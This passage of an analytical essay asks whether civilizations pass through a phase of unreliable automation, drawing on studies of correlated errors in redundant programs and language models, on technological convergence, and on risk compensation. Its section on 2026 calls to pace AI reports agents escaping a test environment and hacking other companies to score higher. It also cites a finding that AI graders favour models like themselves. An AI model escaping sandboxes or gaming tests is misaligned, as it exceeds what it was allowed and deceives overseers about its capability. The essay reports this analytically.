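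Suppose three checkers decide by majority vote, each errs 1% of the time, and a tenth of each checker's errors come from a cause that affects all of them at once. All three then fail together 0.1% of the time, and voting can't correct those failures. Their other errors, at 0.9% each, produce a wrong majority about 0.02% of the time. The total is about 0.12%, four times the rate for independent checkers. Adding more checkers hardly helps, because the 0.1% from the shared cause remains.

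| Number of checkers | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, one tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |

Going from three to five checkers makes the system thirty times safer if the checkers fail independently. If they can also fail from a common cause, the two extra checkers prevent most of the independent failures, which were already rare, but don't reduce the 0.1% due to the common cause.

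### Separately written programs fail together

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson measured how often programs written by different people fail together. Some engineers had proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and all the versions run at once and vote on the result. Its supporters assumed that the versions would fail independently. To test this, Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write a program from a single specification without discussing it with each other, as they reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson accepted 27 versions, each of which had passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 on the same million randomly generated cases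 and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual error rates would have led to about 126 such cases, a tenth as many. In two cases, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. For example, the specification asked whether three points lay on a straight line, and some programmers checked only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Programs from different universities also failed on the same cases, so a shared teacher cannot explain the overlap.

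Knight and Leveson had tested one small program, written mostly by people with less than a year of professional experience. They concluded only that voting might improve reliability less than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and the pair published a reply. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, added that no experiment could establish independence at the extreme levels of reliability that life-critical systems need.

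Some systems avoid part of the problem by treating disagreement as an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if their results differed. This catches every error that only one program makes, but it requires a safe state to fall back on. Trains can stop for a while, but a power grid that shuts down whenever its controllers disagree is failing to do its job.

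Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Working from the same specification, different models wrote programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the same kind of acceptance test. More than half of these never failed in a million cases. Yet two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

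Voting still helped a great deal. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, and the average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once per million.

### Do better models share more of their mistakes?

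Two studies from 2025 suggested that capable machines share more of their errors than weak ones do. If they shared fewer, competence would eventually make redundancy work as intended.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models on two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the other, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company shared errors more often, as did models with the same architecture. Even after allowing for these factors, the more accurate two models were, the more similar their errors were.

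Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure. Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are usually right, so the researchers calculated how much agreement to expect from independent models of the same accuracy and counted only the excess. This excess rose as models became more capable. The researchers also had models grade other models' answers. The graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, which is a serious problem for any plan that uses AI to check AI.

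The errors of more recent models are also strongly correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation *ρ* between their errors was 0.56. Three judges with this correlation are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, according to the standard formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), which gives 3/2.12. A majority vote of the three models was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than their individual average of 92%.

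Adding different kinds of model makes a group more independent but can make its vote less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the eleven were equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but their vote was right only 91.5% of the time, less often than with the three strong models alone. Weaker models can also outvote the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

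Some of the apparent trend may come from errors in the tests. If the answer key were wrong for 3% of questions, perfect models would all be marked wrong on exactly those questions, and their errors would look perfectly correlated. As models improve, such mistakes account for a larger share of their measured errors. Faulty tests are common enough for this to matter. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 tasks in one well-known test of customer-service agents because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

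Some evidence also goes against the trend. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems, and the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Even so, a vote among three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement expected if failures were independent, and only 27% when the same model wrote all three. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a program had to accept. If the same is true elsewhere, redundancy helps least in the unusual conditions where people most need it.

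So it remains uncertain whether better models share more of their errors, but they do share many. Knight and Leveson suggested a possible reason. Ordinary testing may catch faults peculiar to one program more easily than faults that reflect a common misunderstanding, so the faults that survive are disproportionately shared. Repair would then raise the correlation even as it made each machine better. If repair removes nine tenths of the three checkers' individual errors but none of the shared ones, each checker errs 0.19% of the time instead of 1%, and more than half of its errors are shared instead of a tenth. The majority errs 0.10% of the time, down from 0.12%. The correlation can therefore rise without making the system more dangerous, but further repairs of the same kind, or further checkers, will then bring almost no improvement until somebody finds the common cause.

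### Granting all four arguments

The window is shorter if it starts later or ends sooner. Three of the four arguments concern when it ends. Definition and perfection describe a machine that has already crossed the safety threshold, while repair and redundancy help machines cross it sooner. Suppose repair and redundancy bring the safe controller forward from year 25 to year 14. If the operator still sends the crew home in year 10, the grid spends four years in the window instead of fifteen. That greatly reduces the risk, and it weakens the claim that the phase is lethal more than the claim that it is universal.

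Only selection by buyers can remove the remaining four years, by making the operator wait. The claim that the window never opens therefore depends entirely on buyer selection. This works only if buyers can see how unreliable a machine is and bear most of the harm if they misjudge it, and competence doesn't guarantee either condition.

Safeguards can even interfere with the selection of reliable systems. Suppose a regulator approves only systems that err less than 0.05% of the time. A system with three checkers passes if the regulator assumes that their errors are independent, which gives a rate of 0.03%. If a tenth of the errors are shared, the true rate is 0.12%, more than twice the limit. Knight and Leveson found advocates of voting who argued that each program could be less reliable than one working alone, and even a suggestion that the software could come by mail order from hobbyists.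 In such cases redundancy makes the machine safer but also leads people to trust it sooner, and the phase of widespread but unreliable automation shrinks only if the gain in safety outweighs the earlier trust.

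## The case that it depends on the civilization

Even if humans are going through a phase of unreliable automation, it doesn't follow that every other civilization must. Civilizations with different origins would converge on this phase only if nearly all of them faced the same pressure to hand work over to machines early, invented cheap, unreliable machines before better ones, and had no workable way to avoid the phase. The pressure arises wherever several adopters compete and part of the harm falls on others. The order of inventions and the possibility of avoiding the phase are harder to settle.

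### Can a civilization reorder its inventions?

In an online discussion of the Great Filter, one commenter doubted that civilizations would tend to die just before building AI. The commenter argued that such a filter would probably be a technology, and that different civilizations would develop technologies in different orders. A destructive invention would stop nearly all of them at that point only if it came directly before superintelligence on the "technology tree", the map of which inventions depend on which. The commenter suggested AI-powered weapons as a possible example, and wanted a historian to say how often real societies had been advanced in some technologies but behind in others.

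The argument works well against nuclear weapons as a filter. Computers do not depend on nuclear fission, so a species on a planet with little uranium might build thinking machines first. The argument works less well against the window of unreliable automation, because an unreliable controller is an early version of a reliable one. If Christiano's argument from continuity holds, engineers anywhere will be able to build the unreliable controller first. But civilizations can differ in what else they have when it arrives, and that could let them avoid the window.

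### Copying minds before building them

Robin Hanson, who named the Great Filter, described one such alternative in *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" is an emulated mind. Engineers would make one by scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a model of its cells on a computer, which wouldn't require a theory of how intelligence works. Hanson expected ems to arrive before human-level AI because progress in AI software had seemed slow to him, and he thought they would then take over nearly all work. An em copied from an experienced grid operator would start out roughly as robust as that operator, including in sensing when a reading looks wrong, so replacing the operator with the em would not begin a phase of unreliable automation.

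Humans are developing AI before brain emulation. In 2024, when companies were already selling AI that wrote software, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. Another species might achieve emulation first if it had simpler brains or better microscopes. But emulation needs very powerful computers, and a civilization would probably have weaker ones for decades beforehand. Those could be enough for unreliable automation, since the Soviet warning system needed only the computers of the early 1980s. A civilization that developed emulation first could therefore avoid a phase of unreliable AI and still go through one caused by ordinary software.

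Copies also fail differently from people. Suppose that 1,000 power stations each have an operator with a one in 1,000 chance of misreading a rare signal. If the operators are different people who err independently, about one station fails when the signal comes. If they are identical copies in the same state of mind, there is a 99.9% chance that no station fails and a 0.1% chance that all do. The average number of failures is the same, but a society can usually survive losing one station and may not survive losing all of them. Since Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred very productive people, ems might have to be more robust than humans before they could safely replace humans everywhere.

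### Proving programs before using them

A civilization might instead develop formal verification far ahead of machine learning and not let unproved programs run dams. A proof covers only what the specification covers, but even if a proved machine never errs, whether people choose it depends on its price. In the earlier example, an unproved machine costs 5 per task and errs 2% of the time, so an adopter who loses *L* per error pays 5 + 0.02*L* per task on average. If an error-free proved machine costs 40 per task, the adopter prefers it only when *L* is above 1,750. If it costs 6, the threshold falls to 50.

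Insisting on proof therefore works best if proving a program correct takes almost no effort by the time automation begins. On Earth, programmers wrote large programs for decades before anyone could prove much about them. Learned systems are also most attractive for jobs that nobody knows how to specify, such as recognising a pedestrian in the rain. A civilization that insisted on proof would have to keep doing those jobs by hand, and any member who broke the rule would gain an advantage.

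### Waiting under a single authority

A society with one ruler, or with a culture that discourages haste, could keep its human operators until the machines were safe. This would work only if the ruler or culture could restrain everyone able to adopt the machines and lasted until the machines matured, and if the society judged their reliability correctly.

Japan's history with guns suggests how a civilization might limit a technology. *On Guns and other Devices* explains that the samurai ruled through superior fighting skill, and that a gun allowed an untrained commoner to kill one. The Tokugawa shoguns, who governed a unified Japan from the early seventeenth century, restricted gun-making for more than two hundred years, though historians dispute how far the country really gave up guns. *On Guns and other Devices* adds that soon after Japan opened to the world, a citizen army with rifles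 put down a samurai rebellion and saved the new Meiji government.

So a single authority with no close rivals can hold back a useful technology for a long time. But the shoguns did this to protect their own position, and a ruler with the same motive might rush to automate the army to remove the risk of mutiny. Political unity removes only one reason to automate quickly, the fear of falling behind rivals.

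### Improving too fast for anyone to adopt

The last way to avoid the phase is to improve the machines so quickly that nobody has time to install the unreliable ones. In the earlier cost example, the window opens when the machine's error rate falls to 4.85% and closes at 1.05%, so the rate has to halve about 2.2 times in between. The window lasts more than four years if the rate halves every two years, but only about ten weeks if it halves every month. Few grid operators could complete a purchase in ten weeks.

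This requires reliability to improve quickly. Rapid gains in capability alone could make matters worse, because machines would reach the trust threshold sooner. Fast progress also leaves less time for testing. And when people can replace a machine's software overnight, they may stop waiting for a reliable version and install today's, expecting an update to fix it. Adoption might then speed up as much as improvement does.

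### Independent inventors

Each of these routes is possible but needs special conditions. People who expect convergence can still point to evidence that history repeats itself, starting with inventions. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas's 1922 paper "Are Inventions Inevitable?" listed 148 inventions and discoveries that people had made independently. Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* says that most of the duplicates came within the same decade, and attributes them to people building new ideas from parts already available. In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 examples and observed that scholars had been rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery itself since at least the early nineteenth century.

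The blog (Roughly) Daily points out that lists of inventions made independently by more than one person do not show how common such inventions are. The 148 cases Ogburn and Thomas listed would be 74% of a pool of 200 important inventions but 0.74% of a pool of 20,000.

The inventors also had the same parts. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, who both patented integrated circuits in 1959, were American engineers working with transistors. Their case supports Amodei's view that someone was bound to find the recipe for powerful AI once humans had the transistor, but it is little evidence of what a species that had different parts to work with would build first.

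The economist Robert Heilbroner argued in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) that technology advances in a fairly fixed sequence. Steam-mills follow hand-mills, for example, because they need knowledge and metalworking that earlier societies lack. But he thought machines shape history most strongly when technical change is no longer held back and the institutions to guide it are still rudimentary. A civilization whose institutions matured first might develop the same machines in the same order but use them differently.

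### The parallel rise of complex societies

Societies with little or no contact are a better test than inventors who read the same journals. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) note in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* that farming villages arose independently in about a dozen regions after the last Ice Age. Cities followed in many of them.

In 2018, Peter Turchin (not the Turchin who co-wrote the survey of AI catastrophes) and colleagues measured how similar such developments were. They used Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological knowledge, to describe 414 societies from 30 regions over 10,000 years. They combined 51 variables into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the capital, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, texts and money. Then they looked for the weighted combination of the nine that accounted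 for the most variation between societies. It accounted for 77%, compared with about 11% if the characteristics had been unrelated, and societies' scores on it almost always rose with time. A society with a large population usually had writing, money and several levels of officials.

Shin and colleagues reanalysed the data and found more variety than the 77% suggests. In their example of points along a wave, a straight line through the middle accounts for 98% of the variation but misses the wave completely. When they added the second most important combination, accounting for another 6%, they found that societies on average grew first in size, then mainly in writing, texts and money, and then in size again. Their paths spread apart in the middle period and came together later. Shin and colleagues caution that the later similarity may only mean that societies had reached the top of scales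 designed for the pre-modern world.

They also found that nearly every Old World region gained information-processing capacity in the middle period, but the six regions in the Americas did not follow that pattern. The Inca ruled a large empire from Cuzco with knotted cords instead of writing. The commenter on the Great Filter had asked about this sort of lopsided technology tree, and here it appeared within a single species.

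Other work adds less independent support than it seems to. In *The two types of society*, Miranda and Freeman (2020) sorted 271 past societies from a version of Seshat into two broad types. This might suggest that societies tend to settle into a few stable forms, but Shin and colleagues concluded that the two clusters they saw in Seshat's data were probably a statistical artefact. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* identifies eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which rely on Seshat, so any bias in the databank could affect most of the field.

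The overall trend toward complexity is still fairly clear. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that increases in complexity appear to be more common than decreases, although many societies shrank when they failed to develop institutions able to control a larger area. Humans in different places tend to build large states, but this doesn't show that they would all automate in the same way. Modern computing had only one origin and spread through a world that was already connected, so there are no independent cases to compare, as there are with the dozen origins of farming.

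### Competition as a selector

A common pressure could still produce the same result everywhere. In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed one, which he called "military–economic adaptationism". People can choose among technologies, but societies that choose weaker ones lose wars and markets to those that choose stronger ones, and either copy the winners or disappear. Dafoe thinks this reconciles two schools of thought. Scholars who study a single workshop or town see people shaping their tools, while those who study many societies over centuries see competition narrowing the options.

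Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested part of this idea on two centuries of data. They found that countries adopted new technology faster when power was spread among more states, which they attribute to governments' fear of attack or coercion. This also lends some support to the route through a single authority, since it implies that adoption slows when there are fewer serious rivals.

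Competition favours whatever wins in the time it takes one rival to overtake another. Suppose that automating early makes a society grow 1% a year faster than its rivals but gives it a 0.5% chance each year of a ruinous failure. After 20 years it is 22% ahead and has about a 90% chance of having avoided ruin. After 500 years, that chance falls to 8%. If its cautious rivals are still independent, they will probably outlast it. If it has conquered them or forced them to copy it, no cautious society remains. Dafoe's mechanism therefore favours a phase of unreliable automation most where failures are rare and conquest is quick. The mechanism is much weaker where oceans or interplanetary distances protect cautious societies, and it doesn't apply to a civilization that never had rivals.

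### One planet, one biology

Biologists have argued for decades over a similar question. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life and playing it again, and expected a different outcome each time, almost certainly without humans. Simon Conway Morris replied in *Life's Solution* (2003) that evolution repeatedly produces the same traits. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, separately evolved camera-like eyes. Conway Morris thought something like human intelligence was nearly inevitable.

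The philosopher Russell Powell, in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), asks how independent the repetitions are. Related animals often inherit the same developmental machinery, so when they evolve the same feature they may be reusing a shared starting point. Repetition of that kind cannot show what unrelated life would do. The objection is stronger for human societies, whose members all have nearly the same brain, length of childhood and appetite for status. Many societies also copied from their neighbours, so thirty regions on one planet provide far less evidence than thirty planets would.

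Let *u* again be the fraction of civilizations that enter the window, and suppose we start by treating every value of *u* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If we then observe *n* independent civilizations and all of them entered the window, the probability that *u* exceeds 0.9 is 1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹.

| Independent civilizations seen, all in the window | Probability that *u* exceeds 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
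| 1 | 19% |
| 30 | 96% |

Even if everyone agrees that Earth is in the window, Earth alone raises the probability only from 10% to 19%. The chance that *u* exceeds 0.999999, as the Great Filter would require, is then about two in a million. Someone already convinced by the arguments from competition and cost would start from a higher estimate, but their conclusion would rest mostly on those arguments.

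Evidence from Earth can still show what is possible, help test mechanisms, and refute the claim that people always adopt whatever is profitable. Researchers can compare societies with strong and weak liability, or trace the different routes Britain and the United States took to safer steam boilers. If early handover on Earth varies with competition and spillovers, then predicting how common it is among other civilizations means predicting how many of them have competitors whose failures hurt others.

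### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, collected such refutations in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Her examples include human cloning, genetic modification of humans, geoengineering and nuclear power. She finds the genetic modification of humans especially telling because it might make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country has pursued it, even without a formal agreement against it. American regulators also barred human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about half a million people a year worldwide.

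Grace's list has the same weakness as Ogburn and Thomas's: it gives examples but no rate. Most of her cases also differ from automation in what the adopter gains. A genetically modified child would take twenty years to contribute anything to the economy, whereas a firm that automates a task saves money the same week. Restraint can also fail. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The vaccine case also shows that holding back a technology can lead to a great many deaths if it would have been safe.

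But avoiding the window takes less restraint than giving up a technology. A civilization only has to delay the handover until its machines are safe, and in several of Grace's cases, people delayed something profitable for decades.

### The 2026 calls to pace AI

AI became a test of restraint in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a closed testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Nolan (2026) covers in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signers wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.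 They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The open letter from frontier lab employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger thezvi emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the text. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Most employees did not sign. In an early count quoted by thezvi, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

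Stronger requests followed in September. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree among themselves on a way to pace development immediately. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) urged companies to improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. This approach tries to shorten the window by holding back the machines' abilities while safety catches up, which is the reverse of relying on rapid progress.

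In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself, especially when the proposal came from the company currently winning. Karpf insists that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. On this view, the course of AI in our own civilization depends partly on how that civilization regulates it.

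In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier as a whole. Amodei had called humanity's passage "inevitable" in January, and in this essay he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. These statements are compatible because the length and danger of an unavoidable passage can still depend on what people do. He still opposed a pause, partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build AI first.

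Anthropic's measures show some restraint, but also its limits. Amodei recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

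As of early December 2026, the letter's request and Amodei's plan for legislation were proposals, not law. They concern how fast companies develop AI, and would not directly stop anyone from putting an existing model in charge of a water supply. Their effect on the window depends on whether they delay trust or safety more. Suppose people would otherwise start trusting a machine in year 10 and it would become safe in year 25. If pacing moves those dates to years 16 and 27, the window shrinks from fifteen years to eleven. But if engineers need the more capable models to make machines reliable, both dates may slip by six years, leaving the window at fifteen.

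## The case that the phase never ends

The grid controller in the earlier examples becomes safe in year 25, and the window closes. This assumes that the controller has the same job in year 25 as in year 10. When a machine becomes more reliable, people may give it more to do, run it faster or watch it less, and the new job may require a more reliable machine than the old one did. On this view, unreliable automation is a lasting condition of technological societies, because people respond to each gain in reliability by relying on machines more.

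### The arithmetic of handing over more

The expected number of serious failures in a year is *N* × *p*, where *N* is the number of decisions that people delegate to machines that year and *p* is the chance that any one of them ends in a serious failure. If machines make a million decisions and *p* is one in 10,000, the expected number is 100. The table shows what happens after the failure rate falls tenfold.

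| Growth in delegation | Decisions per year | Failure rate | Expected serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Threefold | 3 million | 1 in 100,000 | 30 |
| Tenfold | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| Hundredfold | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |

In the last row, each decision is ten times safer, but there are ten times as many failures. Cutting supervision also increases failures by raising *p*, since fewer people are there to catch a mistake before it does harm.

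The phase can end only if the failure rate falls faster than the number of decisions made by machines grows. If delegation doubles every two years, the failure rate has to halve in less than two years, and keep doing so until failures are rare enough. The acceptable failure rate falls as people delegate more. A society that can tolerate 10 serious failures a year needs a rate below one in 100,000 when machines make a million decisions a year, and below one in 10 million when they make 100 million.

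How much people delegate to machines may depend on how reliable the machines are. Suppose that each tenfold fall in the failure rate leads people to delegate 10^*s* times as much. The number of failures then changes by a factor of 10^(*s* − 1). If *s* is 0, failures fall tenfold. If *s* is 1, they stay the same, and if it is 2, they rise tenfold, as in the last row of the table. For the phase to last forever through this mechanism alone, *s* has to stay at 1 or above.

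The formula includes the failures that machines cause but not the ones they prevent. Of the 100 million decisions in the last row, perhaps 20 million are ones that people used to make themselves, getting one in 50,000 badly wrong. People caused 400 failures a year in that work and machines cause 200, so delegating it made it safer. The other 80 million decisions are new and add 800 failures a year. Growing delegation is dangerous when it creates new activity or takes over work that humans still do better.

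### Stretched systems

The "law of stretched systems", an idea from the study of complex workplaces that David Woods and Erik Hollnagel made widely known, holds that every system runs at its capacity. People exploit any improvement "to achieve a new intensity and tempo of activity", as Woods (2002) writes in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*. Woods credits the idea to several earlier researchers and illustrates it with a study of the 1991 Gulf War. Much of the military equipment in that war was meant to reduce fatigue and simplify the operators' tasks. Commanders instead used it to demand more of the operators, faster and in more complicated ways, and almost none of it reduced the operators' workload.

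Hospitals show how this can lead to danger. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes how modern management and information systems allowed hospitals to run with less spare capacity. At one large American hospital that was full for about five weeks, a patient could not leave the operating theatre because the recovery room had no space. A patient in the recovery room was waiting for an intensive care bed. The patient in that bed was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was still occupied by a man waiting for a relative to take him home. In another case, doctors cancelled an operation after anaesthetising the patient, because the intensive care bed they were counting on did not come free. The hospitals were using their beds more efficiently, but had lost the slack that used to absorb small delays.

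The law is a generalisation from case studies, and nobody has measured how much of each improvement people use to do more work. It also concerns effort and output more than safety. A hospital that treats twice as many patients with the same number of accidents has stretched itself, but each patient is safer than before.

### Drift toward the boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen, the Danish safety researcher who later co-wrote the hospital paper, pictures an organisation as a point that moves within three boundaries: bankruptcy, more work than its staff can bear, and accidents. Managers push the point away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and workers push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. People learn from small everyday variations in their work which shortcuts save money or effort. Both pressures drive the point toward the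 accident boundary, although nobody has decided to take a bigger risk.

One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different departments had made separate decisions about passenger numbers, cargo, timetables and crew working patterns. Each was trying to be efficient, and none could see how the decisions would combine. Rasmussen argues that backup safeguards can hide this process. When one lapses, the others still hold, so nothing visible happens and people have no reason to restore it.

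Rasmussen expects people to adapt to a wider safety margin by using it up. Safety campaigns counteract this only while they last, which is why he writes that the struggle for a good safety culture "will never end". Cook and Rasmussen add that organisations set their own limit some way inside the true boundary of safe operation. Staff sometimes cross this limit, and if no accident follows, the organisation gradually accepts the riskier practice as normal. Only an accident shows for certain where the true boundary is. More reliable machines could make this worse, because a longer run without accidents leaves more time for the limit to move outwards.

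Rasmussen drew his evidence largely from disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. Organisations that drifted a little and then stopped do not appear in such a sample, so it cannot show how common unchecked drift is. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation. This shows that the theory is coherent, but not how often real organisations drift in that way.

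Some organisations evidently keep their limits relatively fixed, and their staff share an accurate idea of how close they are working to those limits. Cook and Rasmussen call these "high reliability" organisations and give American commercial aviation and nuclear power as examples. Regulators usually watch these industries closely. Rasmussen also proposed finding the limits, making them visible and letting people practise working near them, which he thought more promising than safety campaigns or wider safety margins.

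### Do people use up added safety?

Individuals are easier to measure than organisations. Risk compensation is the theory that people respond to protection by taking more risks. Hedlund, in a lecture on injury prevention, described it as the idea that they "use up" the extra safety. The economist Sam Peltzman made the theory famous in 1975, when he concluded that American car safety standards had not reduced deaths overall because drivers in safer cars drove more aggressively. According to *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, later work showed that his results were wrong. A stronger theory, risk homeostasis, holds that people adjust their behaviour until the danger they perceive returns to the level they prefer. Under this theory, *s* is 1 if people perceive the danger correctly.

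The best evidence for full compensation comes from anti-lock brakes, which stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes an experiment in Munich in which researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without these brakes. The drivers who had them were in somewhat more accidents, and the researchers found that some were less attentive because they felt safer. Purdue News reported a similar result from Washington State, where more dangerous driving seemed to cancel the modest benefits of airbags and anti-lock brakes.

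Other studies of the same brakes reached different conclusions. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, lent people instrumented cars for two months, with the anti-lock brakes working in only one of those months, and found no significant difference in how they drove. TRL, a British transport laboratory, suggested another reason some drivers might not benefit: they may be physically less able than younger men to work the brakes.

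For seat belts, the evidence is mostly against compensation. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, looked at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who get no protection from a driver's belt but would suffer if belted drivers became careless. Using data from every American state between 1983 and 1997, they found no significant increase. Some earlier studies had found one, probably because they overlooked that people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year. The government had predicted 5,536, but careless driving does not seem to explain the gap.

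The evidence on bicycle helmets is similar. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three were mixed, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory. In one of the two, Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, had volunteers wear an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group took more risks in a laboratory task, although the task involved no cycling and the helmet offered no protection in it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people stood closer to someone wearing a face mask, but *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* concluded that the compensation was partial at best.

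Seat belts and helmets only protect people, whereas automation also does some of their work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021), studied 40 drivers around Boston whose cars had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car in front. On motorways, the drivers were 24% more likely to break the speed limit with the system on. *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* gives the figures as 95% with the system on and 77% with it off. In the zones where the system made the most difference, speeders went about one mile per hour further over the limit, which by a standard formula raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%. This estimate leaves out the system's benefits, such as keeping a longer distance from the car in front, so the net effect could be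 safer driving.

Drivers also supervised less. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month of using a system that both steered and controlled speed, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start.

*Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023), a much larger study, found that the response varies between people. It compared speeding tickets across 2.6 million cars in Israel. Models with systems that warn of a collision, a lane departure or a nearby pedestrian had roughly 11–14% more tickets, after the researchers adjusted for mileage and the number of cars. But the difference appeared only among drivers prone to other violations. The study cannot rule out that faster drivers choose cars with these systems.

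Most of this evidence puts *s* for individuals somewhere between 0 and 1, which would let the phase end. Companies may respond more strongly than individuals. A driver who speeds saves a few minutes and may die in a crash, whereas a company can profit from every extra task it automates while others bear much of the harm. Giving up some safety isn't always a mistake, either. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn’t* points out that getting somewhere sooner is itself a benefit. A society might knowingly accept a steady number of failures in return for much more of what the machines produce.

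### Limits to exposure

The most direct objection is that exposure cannot grow forever. A society has only so many dams, power stations and water mains. Once machines run all of them, *N* stops growing, and any further gain in reliability reduces the number of failures.

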